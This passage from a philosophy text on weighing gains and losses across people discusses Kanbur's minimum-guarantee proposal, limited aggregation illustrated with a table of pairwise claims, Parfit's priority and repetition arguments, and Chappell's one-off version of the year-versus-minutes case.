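Kanbur suggests a general system of taxes and benefits that keeps everyone at or above a minimum society accepts, so that officials can judge each policy by its total gain. In the example, with transferable utility and a minimum of 4, the group could choose B and move 3 units from the first person to the third, which gives (11, 8, 4). The total is 23, against 22 for C, and the third person is as well off as in C. But that person has 1 unit less than at the start, so a minimum that protects people from poverty can still leave some of them worse off.

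The system needs to work quickly. Kanbur remarks that someone who has lost a job through trade reform will take little comfort in hearing that they will find another in five years. He adds that some people who lose from the reform but remain above the minimum would need separate compensation, or they might block it.

### When the numbers count

Jones's case suggests another limit. Perhaps a loss can be outweighed only by gains that are each comparable with it in size. Philosophers call this view *limited aggregation*. Under this view, we may save five lives instead of one, but we may not leave Jones in pain so that people can watch football.

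One simple version compares two options at a time. Each person has a claim to the option that is better for them, and the strength of the claim is how much better off that option would make them. We ignore any claim less than half as strong as the strongest claim on the other side, and add up the rest on each side.

| Comparison | Claims to the first option | Claims to the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
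| B or A | 8 and 2 | 5 | B |
| B or C | 2 and 2 | 3 | B |
| C or A | 6 | 2 | C |

B beats A, C and the starting point. In the comparison with C, the first two people's claims of 2 count because each is more than half as strong as the third person's claim of 3, and together they outweigh it. If claims had to be at least three-quarters as strong to count, these two would not, and C would beat B. C also beats A, because the first person's claim to C is three times as strong as the third person's claim to A.

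So limited aggregation gives the third person little protection when the main beneficiary gains a lot. It makes a bigger difference when many people each gain a little. Suppose 12,000 people each gain 0.001 and one person loses 4. The total rises by 8, as it does in B, but each gain is too small to count against the loss, so the rule forbids the change. A version that also gave stronger claims to people who are badly off would protect the third person better in the original example.

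The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that the size of the claims explains our reaction to Jones. We may instead want to help him because he is much worse off than the viewers. *Separateness of Persons* supports this reading with a case where a billion poor people each lose a dollar so that someone already rich can gain a billion. This seems clearly wrong, but a rule that ignores small losses would allow it. Giving priority to the worse off explains our reactions to both cases. But if the extra weight given to the worse off is finite, a large enough audience would still outweigh Jones's pain. Utilitarians answer that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable because we can't really grasp them.

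Parfit also used repetition to argue against ignoring small benefits. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute each. Now imagine a community of just over a million people that makes this choice once for each member. If it always chooses the year, everyone gains one year. If it always chooses the minutes, everyone gains a minute from each of the other decisions, which adds up to about two years, since a year contains about half a million minutes. Ignoring the minutes therefore leaves everyone about a year worse off than they could have been.

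Chappell extends the argument to a single choice. If the value of an extra minute does not depend on the other decisions, a million minutes are worth more than a year even if the community makes the choice only once.

That is a good reason to think the minutes add up to more well-being, but a weaker reply to someone who would lose the year in a one-off choice, because that person gets nothing from the other million decisions. Parfit's community benefits from adding up small gains because its members take turns at losing. If the same person lost every time, the total would grow just as fast, but that person would have no more reason to accept the losses than someone who loses in a one-off choice.
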